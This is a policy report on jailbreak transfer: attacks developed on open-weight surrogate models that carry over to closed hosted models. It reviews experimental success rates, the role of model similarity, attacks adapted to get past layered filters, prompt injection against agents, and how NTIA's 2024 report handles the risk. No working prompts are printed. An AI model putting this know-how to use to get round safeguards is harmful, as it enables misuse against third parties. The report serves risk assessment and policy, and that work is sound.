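# How rules on open-weight AI release treat jailbreaks that carry over to closed models

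## How a published model can be used against a closed one

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published such models, and governments have spent several years deciding what, if anything, a developer should have to check before publishing one. Most of that discussion concerns what people could do with the published model itself. But an attacker can also practice on a published model to work out how to get past the protections on a closed one, which another company runs without releasing its parameters. This report covers that effect and how four bodies of rules and guidance treat it: a 2024 US government report, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, US state laws on models that took very large amounts of computation to train, and the advice of government safety institutes.

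### Weights, safeguards and jailbreaks

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute its answer to a prompt. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

Many companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Users can reach such a hosted (or closed) model only through an app or a programming interface, by sending a prompt and getting back an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from a model that outsiders cannot use at all to one released with all its code and data. The most important change for attacks comes when outsiders can download the weights. Licence terms decide whether a model counts as open source in the strict sense, but *Open-Sourcing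 Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that they will do little to deter someone who intends serious harm. A developer also cannot undo the release, because copies will still circulate after it removes the model from download sites.

Developers try to stop misuse with safeguards. Some are built into the weights, chiefly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Others operate outside the weights, namely filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and bans on accounts that abuse the model. The developer of a hosted model controls both kinds, but a person who runs downloaded weights can leave out the external ones and undo the refusals with some further training.

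A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), whose taxonomy of attacks supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines it as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Finding a jailbreak against a hosted model is slow and risks detection, because the attacker sees little beyond the model's answers, and every failed attempt passes through the provider's monitoring and may get the account closed. An attacker who downloads a model can look inside it while it runs and try as many inputs as the hardware allows, without any provider monitoring the attempts.

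An attacker may develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model, then try it on a closed one. The open-weight model is called the surrogate, and the attack transfers if it also works on the closed model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transferability similarly and adds that the two models may differ in architecture or training data. NIST describes open-weight models as "feasible attack vectors" for this use against systems that outsiders can only query.

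A jailbreak developed on an open model may not work on a closed one. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), strong jailbreaks transfer more reliably between models with similar internal representations. A prompt that works on an unfiltered open model must also get past any filters the closed model's provider has added. Only measurement can establish how often attacks succeed despite both obstacles.

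An attacker who can strip the safeguards from an open model has little reason to attack a hosted one unless the hosted one is better at the task, as it usually is at the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of advanced open-weight models behind the best closed ones at "only several months", and Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year. That gap gives attackers a motive but also limits what they gain, since the extra harm comes only from what the hosted model can do that a stripped open model can't yet.

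### Three routes from a release to harm

In the most familiar kind of misuse, someone downloads the released model, removes its safeguards and uses that same model for purposes such as fraud or writing malicious software.

A release can also expose the same developer's hosted products to attack. Companies often publish one model and sell access to another. OpenAI, for example, published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 but kept the weights of GPT-5 private. A developer can also build a closed consumer product on an open base model, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes in its 2024 report. In either case, an attacker could use the published model as a surrogate for the hosted one.

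Finally, a release can expose hosted models that belong to other developers, which is the risk this report covers. It is easy to miss because the harm appears in a product that the releasing developer does not run. That developer has no logs of the attack, cannot fix the weakness and will not hear from the product's customers. The company under attack may catch the jailbreak, but the prompt may not contain any trace of the model used to develop it.

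*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists the risks of open release under misuse and accidents. The misuse risks include developers' loss of visibility after release, lower barriers for well-resourced malicious actors, removable safeguards and unenforceable content labels. The accident risks include safety training that wears away during benign fine-tuning, and flaws that spread into products built on the model. None of these headings covers an attack on an unrelated company's hosted model. The omission is understandable because the framework starts from the controls a developer gives up on release, which never included control of a competitor's chatbot.

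Others do name the problem briefly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* says most plainly that "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others". Bengio and colleagues give it two sentences, saying that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and that such weaknesses are harder to find by running the closed models alone.

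Incentives probably make matters worse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a formal model of release decisions in which a private laboratory maximises its profit minus χ times the total harm, where χ is the share of that harm it bears itself. Commey's model covers harm in general. For jailbreaks of another company's product, χ must be close to zero unless a law or contract raises it.

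### What a release adds

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. To find what one release contributes, compare the world with it to the world without it:

added risk = (chance of a successful attack with the release − chance without it) × harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group spends a year trying to get a particular harmful result out of a company's hosted model, and that success would cause $50 million of damage. Without a useful surrogate, the group has a 2% chance of succeeding. Another developer then publishes the first open-weight model that resembles the target, and the chance rises to 10%. The release has added 8 percentage points to the group's chances, and so $4 million to the expected damage.

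Now suppose a developer releases a second, similar model. The first model already gave the group a 10% chance, and the second, a slightly better surrogate, raises it to 11%. The added risk is $0.5 million.

| Invented case | Chance without the release | Chance with it | Added risk at $50 million of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First open model of its kind | 2% | 10% | $4 million |
| Similar open models already exist | 10% | 11% | $0.5 million |
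| First of its kind, and the target's provider uses it to find and repair weaknesses | 2% | 6% | $2 million |

Taken alone, the second model might be just as useful to an attacker as the first, but it scores lower because it came later. This is fair to the second developer but a little dangerous as a general policy, because eight such releases, each adding one point, would together add the same $4 million as the first. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound into a large total even if each one looks acceptable.

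The bottom row of the table takes defence into account. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) observes that much of what researchers know about weaknesses in language models came from studying open-weight models and applying the results to closed ones. Providers of hosted models can run the same tests as attackers and fix what they find, so the chance "with the release" has to be the chance after those fixes. If the fixes were good enough, that chance could fall below 2%, and the release would have made the hosted model safer.

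The chance without the release is harder to estimate, partly because it differs between attackers. Commey accounts for this by writing the expected capability that a release gives an actor as q(1 − a), where q is how useful the model is to that actor and a is the probability that the actor would have had an adequate substitute by then anyway. Commey is writing about the released model's own capability, but the same reasoning applies to surrogates. If the group in the example would have found an equally good surrogate with probability a, its chance without the release is a × 10% + (1 − a) × 2%. The release therefore raises the group's chance to 10% from that level, an increase of (1 − a) × 8 percentage points.

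Commey's baseline assumption for sophisticated adversaries is a rate of 0.95 substitutes a year, which makes *a* about 0.61 after one year. The first release would then add around $1.5 million for such a group instead of $4 million. For an opportunist with no other source, *a* is near zero, so the release would add nearly the full $4 million.

Policy documents usually call this kind of comparison marginal risk, but they don't all use the same baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they raise the risk of intentional misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies". NTIA uses a version of the same test. A baseline of closed models works well for misuse of the released model, but it can miss the risk from jailbreaks that transfer to closed models. Suppose an evaluator asks whether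 a person with the open model could do more harm than a person with a hosted one. The hosted model is more capable and people do sometimes jailbreak it, so the answer may well be no, and the evaluator would put the marginal risk at zero. But if the release made the hosted model easier to jailbreak, the baseline already includes risk that the release created. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by comparing the world with the release to the world without it, including the risk from hosted models in each.

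### Four questions for each set of rules

To see whether a set of rules takes account of transfer, it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. Does the text name transfer to hosted models as a risk?
2. Does it reach the models that attackers would use as surrogates?
3. Does it require anyone to assess the effect?
4. Does it let the effect influence whether, or how, a developer releases the model?

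A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A report can accurately describe how jailbreaks transfer without recommending any action. Rules can require thorough testing of the most capable models but leave out smaller ones below the threshold, which attackers can still use to develop jailbreaks because a surrogate need not be as capable as its target. A developer could also assess and document the effect in full and still publish the weights, if no rule makes release depend on the finding.

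How much a yes matters depends on whether the text is binding law, a voluntary code or guidance. The AI Act and the US state laws are binding law, which creates duties that an authority can enforce, typically with fines. A voluntary code commits only the companies that sign it, although signing a code that accompanies a law may be a convenient way to show compliance with that law. Guidance is a public body's advice to developers, who can ignore it without penalty. NIST, for example, calls its taxonomy of attacks "voluntary guidelines".

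An advisory report, such as NTIA's, affects developers less directly. It gives a government recommendations, and nothing changes for anyone releasing a model until an official or legislature acts on them. These categories shift over time. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 safety report, notes that some risk-management practices are starting to become legal requirements in a small number of regulatory regimes.

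## What experiments show about transfer to closed models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) was the first paper to show on a large scale that automatically generated jailbreaks could carry over to hosted models. The researchers developed prompts on 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight chat models. They then tested the prompts on five hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 388 harmful requests not used in development. They counted an answer as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to fulfil the request.

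| Hosted model | Plain request | One transferred prompt | Any of several transferred prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The same set of prompts worked for nearly nine requests in ten on one hosted model and one in fifty on another. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did badly because Vicuna's developers had trained their model on answers from ChatGPT, which made the surrogate a partial copy of the target. The rates also depend on what counts as a success. In the right-hand column, a request counts if any of several prompts worked, and for PaLM 2 a prompt counts if any of eight answers complied. The researchers warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working, so the table describes only mid-2023.

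NTIA drew on early evidence of this kind in 2024. All of it consists of transfer rates, the share of requests on which a transferred attack works. These rates don't measure how much a release helps an attacker, which depends on how well the same attacker would do by querying the hosted model alone. The plain requests in the table don't supply that comparison, because a serious attacker whose plain request failed would reword it, borrow a known jailbreak or get another model to write variants. If those methods would have worked anyway, the release could have added nothing, even with a transfer rate of 87%.

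### Transfer rates on newer models

Two experiments from 2026 measured transfer rates for fairly recent hosted models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B as the only surrogate and tested 169 attacks, one for each combination of harm, setting and attack type in its test set. A second language model scored every answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), with 0.5 as the threshold for success.

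Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, used a much larger surrogate, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They took 40 attacks that had produced answers with the most harmful grade on that model and replayed them unchanged on hosted models. Their judge model graded answers from 0 to 5, and a 4, meaning a nearly complete harmful answer, counted as success.

| Experiment | Surrogate | Anthropic targets | OpenAI targets | Google targets |
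|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Opus 4.5: 17.5%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 20.8% | GPT-4.1: 29.5%; GPT-5.1: 32.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 36.2%; Gemini 3 Pro: 47.5% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 15.0%; Claude Opus 4.7: 17.5% | GPT-5: 70.0%; GPT-4o-mini: 90.0% | Gemini 3 Flash: 70.0% |

Anthropic's models resisted best in both experiments, as Claude 2 had in 2023, but neither experiment showed why. Wu and colleagues mentioned provider-side filters, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons, but did not separate their effects. Newer models were not reliably harder to attack. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro failed somewhat more often than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

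The 70% figures need some discounting because they come from attacks that had already done as well as possible on the surrogate, and because the judge was gpt-oss-120B itself. If only fully harmful answers count, the rate falls to 17.5% for GPT-5 and 22.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 also comes from the company that released gpt-oss, so that result concerns a developer exposing its own product. The Gemini result is better evidence that a release can expose a competitor. The search did not involve inspecting the surrogate's weights. It only required sending prompts and reading answers, which is also possible with a hosted model, so the open release mainly supplied a target that no provider monitored.

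Other experiments found much less transfer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested a related attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The test used 20 pairs of tasks on which the attack had already worked against the surrogate, Qwen3-4B. The attack succeeded about 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models but mostly failed on models from other families, though it succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

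*APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attacks could get agents that handle payments to send money without permission. The researchers replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models, not counting a setting in which the agent's own instructions told it to comply. Only 83 attacks succeeded against any model. Of those, 43 succeeded against exactly one, and none succeeded against more than five.

Some published rates also look better because the attacks were tested on old models, and a high rate on GPT-3.5 is very little evidence about the models that regulators now worry about. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports a rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo using a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna surrogate, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *SALSA* (November 2026) still uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as its hosted targets.

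### What makes a model a good surrogate

The most systematic evidence on when transfer works comes from open models, because researchers can inspect both the source and the target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (since retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), compared 20 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored the answers for harmfulness and usefulness, and a jailbreak counted as successful on the target if the highest-scoring of the target's ten answers scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

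Angell and colleagues measured similarity using only harmless prompts. They counted two models as similar if both tended to place the same prompts near each other in their internal representations. In highly similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so a developer can't take low similarity as proof of safety.

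They then used distillation to make three surrogates more like their targets, training each on its target's answers to harmless questions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and jailbreaks transferred better afterwards in all three pairs. This supports the 2023 suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT, although every target here was an open model without external filters. It also makes release testing harder, because an attacker may later turn the published weights into a better surrogate than the version the developer tested for transfer before release.

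Some of this resemblance exists without any effort by attackers. *PAL* (2024) notes that many open models share a base model and that developers have distilled many of them from proprietary models.

Attacks developed on several open models together can transfer to a closed model much more often than attacks developed on one. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studied altered images that make AI agents ignore price limits. On GPT-4o, attacks developed on a single open model succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks developed on both models succeeded 41% of the time, and adding two more models raised the rate only to 45%. The figures are rounded, according to the paper, and they concern images, but they complicate the idea that each later release adds less than the one before, because the second model added more than either model achieved alone.

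The 2023 results were less consistent. Adding Guanaco to Vicuna raised the success rate of a single prompt on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. *SALSA* likewise found that an earlier method's success on GPT-4o depended strongly on which open models had supplied its training examples. A regulator therefore can't judge an open model's value as a surrogate from its results on one target, or even by assessing that model alone.

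Results for text may not hold for images either. Earlier attempts to transfer image jailbreaks between models that handle both images and text mostly failed. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that this is because models trained on similar data learn to respond to inputs in similar ways but may arrange their internal representations differently. An attack that depends on this internal arrangement should then transfer only between models whose arrangements are closely aligned, and the paper's experiments support this.

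### Whether a small surrogate is enough

Rules that cover only the largest models leave out smaller surrogates, which is a serious gap only if those work well enough.

Attacks developed on small open models sometimes work on larger models. Wu and colleagues needed only Qwen2.5-14B to achieve all the success rates they report, including 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. In the prompt-injection experiment, attacks from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worked between 24% and 30% of the time on a 235-billion-parameter model in the same family.

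Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly by replaying attacks among four open models. Attacks found on Qwen3-8B worked 64% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B but only 2% of the time on gpt-oss-120B. A larger surrogate did not necessarily help. Attacks found on Llama-3.1-70B worked on gpt-oss-120B 6% of the time, while those found on gpt-oss-20B, a smaller model from the same family as the target, worked 24% of the time. Attacks found on gpt-oss-120B worked on the three smaller models between 46% and 72% of the time.

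So a large surrogate is more likely to work against a hard target, but a small model related to the target may work better than a large unrelated one. None of these results establishes a size below which a model is useless to an attacker.

### Transfer through layers of filters

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested layered safeguards against jailbreaks, combining input checks, a step that modifies the user's prompt, and output checks. Their strongest recommended combination reduced the success of five representative attacks, two of them developed on open models, by 97% on average. The reduction was at least 96% on two newer hosted models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. However, the attacks targeted undefended models, and Luo and Han did not adapt them to the filters.

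In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested attacks on Qwen3-14B with input and output filters around it. They used requests whose answers could cause severe harm, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the maximum harm score. An existing attack that took no account of the filters never succeeded. An attack designed to defeat them succeeded 71% of the time when the researchers could query the system, and 33% of the time when they developed it entirely on a stand-in system.

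The 33% transfer result is probably the most relevant to a well-protected model, but it comes from a laboratory system built with small open-weight filters, and commercial providers may have better ones. It also suggests that surrogates matter for the filters as well as for the model. An attacker can practise on an open-weight safety filter for the same reasons as on an open-weight chatbot.

### What open weights add to query access

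There is now a fair amount of evidence on how often jailbreaks transfer, though it is uneven, and much less on how much open weights help attackers beyond what they could do with query access alone. An ideal experiment would give some attackers open weights and others only query access, with the same target, requests and number of tries. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

Luo and Han come closest, having run 19 kinds of attack on the same 100 harmful requests with the same judge model. Some kinds used prompts developed on open models, mostly 7-billion-parameter ones from 2023, and others needed no access to a model's internals. They counted a request as broken if any try within the budget worked. The table gives the best result for each group.

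| Attack group and number of tries per request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, 15 tries | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| Developed on open models, 15 tries | 100% | 16% | 44% |
| Short fixed templates, 5 tries | 92% | 38% | 8% |
| Templates that disguise the request, 36 tries | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| Prompts written by another model, 80 tries | 95% | 87% | 17% |

On GPT-4o, transferred attacks did little better than plain requests, and a short template did more than twice as well with a third of the tries. The other groups' larger budgets therefore can't be the whole explanation. On Claude Sonnet 4, four of the five transferred attacks reached only 2–5%, no better than plain requests. The fifth reached 44%, but it combined a transferred element with a template, so the surrogate may account for only part of its success.

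These totals limit how much the surrogates can have added. On GPT-4o, the best query-only attack succeeded on 98 of the 100 requests, so a transferred attack could add at most two. On Claude Sonnet 4, the best query-only attack succeeded on 60 requests and the best transferred attack on 44. The transferred attack could have added anywhere from none, if all 44 were among the 60, to 40, if the two sets overlapped as little as possible. The totals don't show the exact number, and a surrogate more like the target might have done better.

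In *JailBound*, Wu and colleagues report attack success on six open models, but no closed ones, before and after refining the same starting prompts on the surrogate. The average rises from about 25% to 48%. The experiment does not show how much of this gain depends on having a surrogate, because it does not include an attacker who puts the same effort into refining the prompts through queries to the target.

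In the *STACK* experiment, the attack with query access again did better than the transferred attack, succeeding 71% of the time against 33%. But it required many attempts on the target and information about which safeguard had blocked each one. A provider might respond to those attempts by tightening its filters, as Luo and Han say some providers do for accounts with repeated violations. The transferred attack needed no practice on the target. So the benefit of open weights to an attacker may be lower risk, which a comparison of final success rates won't capture. That benefit could be large if the provider tolerates five suspicious queries and close to nothing if it tolerates eighty. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that papers on query-only attacks set different query budgets, which makes it hard to use one paper's baseline in another.

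Attackers can also use an open model to guide their queries to a closed one, as in *PAL*. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) notes that an open model may help in this way even when attacks developed on it alone don't transfer. Attacking without that guidance can be prohibitively expensive. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that releasing an open model adds little risk to closed ones.

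Some "query-only" attacks also rely on open models, which is a further problem with the baseline. Luo and Han used Vicuna-13B and Llama-3-70B to write prompts for several of their attacks. These models were assistants rather than surrogates, but an attacker without open weights would have had to find a substitute.

How much a surrogate can help an attacker also depends on how well the target model already resists jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A good surrogate could in principle make much more difference against the last two models than against the first two, where attackers hardly need one.

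There is only indirect evidence on whether transferred jailbreaks would work against the newest closed models. Luo and Han left the most advanced hosted models out of their main experiments because attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one family of fixed disguises worked in 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, counting a success only if four of five judges agreed. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers did best on both. This suggests that a transferred jailbreak would struggle, because it is fixed before it reaches the target. But on the later Fable 5.1, single persuasive prompts succeeded 7.6% of the time, almost as often as a long adaptive search, so a fixed prompt is not always at a large disadvantage, even against a recent model.

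## The 2024 NTIA report names the risk but gives it no role in its recommendations

The US government set out its position on open weights in July 2024, in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. This was before most of the experiments on newer models, and the best-known evidence on jailbreak transfer was a year old and concerned chatbots such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

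### An advisory report

President Biden ordered the report in October 2023 in Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, then advise the president on their risks, benefits and suitable policy. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the White House on telecommunications and the internet, did this work. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events.

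The order concerns "dual-use foundation models", which must have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and have a wide range of uses. They must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

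The report was only advisory, and NTIA did not examine in detail whether existing law would let the government restrict weights.

### Where NTIA describes transfer

NTIA describes the risk in a single sentence of its *Public Safety* chapter. It says that experiments with open weights often help researchers defend against unknown attacks, but "can also illuminate new channels for malicious actors to exploit proprietary models". NTIA's reasons are that open models are easier to manipulate and can share properties with closed ones. Later experiments have supported both.

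The sentence ends a passage on why safeguards protect closed models better than open ones. Transfer complicates this contrast, because one company's release can also weaken the safeguards on another company's hosted model. NTIA does not develop the point. It then considers two public-safety risks, help with weapons and help with cyberattacks, and gives transfer no separate heading.

NTIA returns to attacks on other models in its discussion of cyberattacks, which it says could involve social engineering, malware, or exploiting weaknesses in other AI models. It gives the attacks on AI models one sentence, which mentions data poisoning, prompt injection and data extraction. In note 60, it suggests that attackers might flood a closed model's training data with synthetic content, use generated jailbreak prompts to steal weights and other proprietary material, or use open models to get at personal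 data a closed model was trained on.

Only some of the attacks in note 60 involve transfer. Attackers who flood a training set use the open model to generate text in bulk, so it doesn't matter whether that model resembles the target. An open model that writes jailbreak prompts may also be helping to draft them rather than standing in for the target. The harm in note 60 falls on the provider or on people whose data the provider holds, whereas the usual worry about a transferred jailbreak is that the closed model will help someone hurt third parties.

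NTIA says the marginal cyber risk of open models is unclear and probably varies with the kind of attack. It thinks social engineering and phishing may matter most in the near term. It does not separately estimate the risk from attacks on other models.

### The evidence behind note 41

NTIA supports its sentence on transfer with one example. According to note 41, a method for jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 also works on other models, such as GPT-4 and Claude. The note cites *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

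Seger and her co-authors describe the experiment secondhand, in a passage on how access to weights can help attackers. They say that researchers developed the method on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, and that it then also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the source they cite, reports that the transferred prompts were developed on Vicuna and Guanaco, and lists Llama 2 among the models that the prompts then attacked. Seger and her co-authors thus name Llama 2 in place of Guanaco as a development model, and NTIA names only Llama 2.

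The report also omits the success rates, and "works on" overstates the 2% rate on Claude 2. The word "method" in note 41 is also imprecise, because a method that works on many models may have to be run again on each one, which would require access to the closed model's internals. The risk from open weights comes from finished prompts that carry over to closed models without that access.

NTIA's sentence is still correct despite these slips, because NTIA claims only that such attacks can happen. But the slips change which releases look risky. A reader of note 41 would think of Llama 2, a major release by a large company, but the surrogates in the experiment were small chat models that other developers had adapted from existing open ones. Two of the three had 7 billion parameters, below the 10 billion that NTIA treats as the lower limit of its remit.

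NTIA also cites the original experiment directly, in notes 72 and 73, as evidence that open weights benefit cyber defence and safety research. This is fair, since the researchers warned the companies before publishing. Where the report treats the experiment as evidence of a risk, however, it cites it only second-hand, with the details garbled.

### Applying NTIA's conditions to transfer

NTIA considers only marginal risks and benefits, so that the government does not restrict open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of the two. Most commenters who discussed this approach agreed with it. To count as marginal, a risk must meet three conditions:

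1. **Open versus closed:** the risk differs in size between open dual-use models and closed ones.
2. **Model size and type:** the risk is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including AI models that fall outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. **Already released:** the risk comes from future open models, over and above those that people can already download.

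NTIA adds that the already-released condition matters most for policies that would restrict weights. It also warns that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to release another.

NTIA did not apply these conditions to transfer. Doing so gives a mixed result.

Transfer seems to meet the open-versus-closed condition, because an attacker can practise far more freely on a published model than on a hosted one. The size of this advantage is uncertain, but the condition requires only a difference. However, the closed model produces the harmful answers, so an assessor who sorts harms by the model that produced them would attribute these to the closed model and none to the open release.

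The size condition is harder to meet. If a 7-billion-parameter surrogate works as well for an attacker as one ten times larger, the larger one adds no marginal risk. Attacks from a small surrogate often worked on Llama-3.1-70B but hardly ever on gpt-oss-120B, so whether a large surrogate meets the condition would depend on the target.

An assessor who followed the condition strictly would disregard large surrogates that fail it, because small ones are useful too. But the report does not cover small models, so the assessor would examine neither.

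NTIA lists the cutoff's exclusion of small models as a limitation, noting that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. It also ignores the cutoff where it has good evidence of harm. It concludes that open models increase the marginal risk of AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, based on models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only 860 million parameters. It also says that biological design tools of any size deserve attention if they are capable enough. NTIA could have made the same exception for surrogates. The case for that is arguably stronger, because a surrogate's value depends on how closely it resembles the target as well as on its capabilities.

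The already-released condition would exclude many releases, but not all. Attackers already have plenty of open chat models, so a new one matters only if it is a better surrogate than those or forms a better surrogate when combined with them. A new open model could be a better surrogate if it resembles a new hosted model more closely than any older one does. In the experiment with altered images, two open models together made a much better surrogate than either one alone. An assessor would therefore have to test the new model both alone and in combination with the older ones.

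NTIA doubts that anyone can gather this sort of evidence in time. It says that research on published models reveals little about future ones, and that proof of harm may come only after release. This is too pessimistic about transfer, at least in part. Before releasing a trained model's weights, a developer can develop attacks on the model and test them on current hosted models. It can't test them on future hosted models or predict how other people will modify the weights.

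### How a comparison with closed models can mislead

Using closed models as the baseline can hide the effect of transfer, and an example with invented numbers shows how far this could distort the open-versus-closed condition. Suppose that misuse of one hosted model causes $10 million of harm a year. Another company then publishes an open model, whose misuse causes $16 million of harm a year. Assume that none of this replaces misuse of the hosted model. Attackers also use the open model to develop jailbreaks for the hosted one, which raises the harm from the hosted model to $14 million a year.

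| Invented case | Harm from hosted model | Harm from open model | Gap between them | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | $10 million | none | none to measure | $10 million |
| After the release, without transfer | $10 million | $16 million | $6 million | $26 million |
| After the release, with transfer | $14 million | $16 million | $2 million | $30 million |

Transfer adds $4 million to the total and reduces the gap by $4 million. An assessor who used the gap to measure marginal risk would report $2 million instead of $6 million, and would judge the release less risky because it had done more damage. If transfer added $7 million, the open model would look safer than the hosted one.

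The assessor could hold the hosted model's figure at its earlier level of $10 million. That would stop the gap from shrinking, but the gap would then measure only harm from the open model, so it would still leave out the $4 million. Only the $20 million increase in total harm includes the added harm from both models.

NTIA never calculates a gap like this, but it does treat the two kinds of misuse as alternatives. In the section on weapons, it says more research is needed on the difference in risk between jailbreaking future closed models and augmenting open ones. The comparison is useful if the two routes are independent. They are not independent when jailbreaks transfer, because publishing the open model can make both easier. A sensible official might well notice this problem.

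OpenAI also told NTIA that groups linked to hostile states had used ChatGPT for cyber operations, and that it had taken steps to stop them. NTIA concluded that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available. A surrogate would be most useful to these adversaries.

### Where the risk drops out

NTIA recommends that the government collect evidence on open models, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The government could restrict access to weights or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving filters for phishing emails.

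The first two steps draw heavily on closed models to forecast what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA expects open models to match today's closed ones within months or years, so it recommends auditing the most capable closed models. It does not recommend testing whether open models make closed ones less safe, although the same auditors could do this with the same access.

The main quantity NTIA wants the government to track is the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. In comments to NTIA, the Center for AI Policy estimated this lag at about a year and a half, and the biotechnology company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said the lag had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten.

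For misuse of open models, a long runway is good news because officials have time to prepare. For transfer it is closer to bad news. If open models are two years behind, an attacker who wants the hosted model's best capabilities must jailbreak it or wait two years. If they are two months behind, the attacker can simply wait and then strip the safeguards from an open model. So the recommended indicator can look most reassuring when the motive for transfer is strongest. (A long lag might also make open models worse surrogates, which would offset some of this. The runway doesn't measure that either.)

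NTIA recognises that capability is not the only thing that matters. It lists ten factors that officials might use to decide which models to monitor, including parameter count, training compute, training data, architecture, range of tasks, number of users and evaluation scores. The list does not include how useful a model is for attacking other models. Training data and architecture do affect how closely two models resemble each other, but NTIA includes them as signs of how powerful a model may be.

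It is also missing from the appendix, where NTIA gives a worked template for monitoring one risk. The example is that foundation models might increase the number of people able to make a weapon. Officials would track two indicators:

- how much specialist knowledge someone needs to use the model for this purpose, from a doctorate down to that of an average adult;
- where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop.

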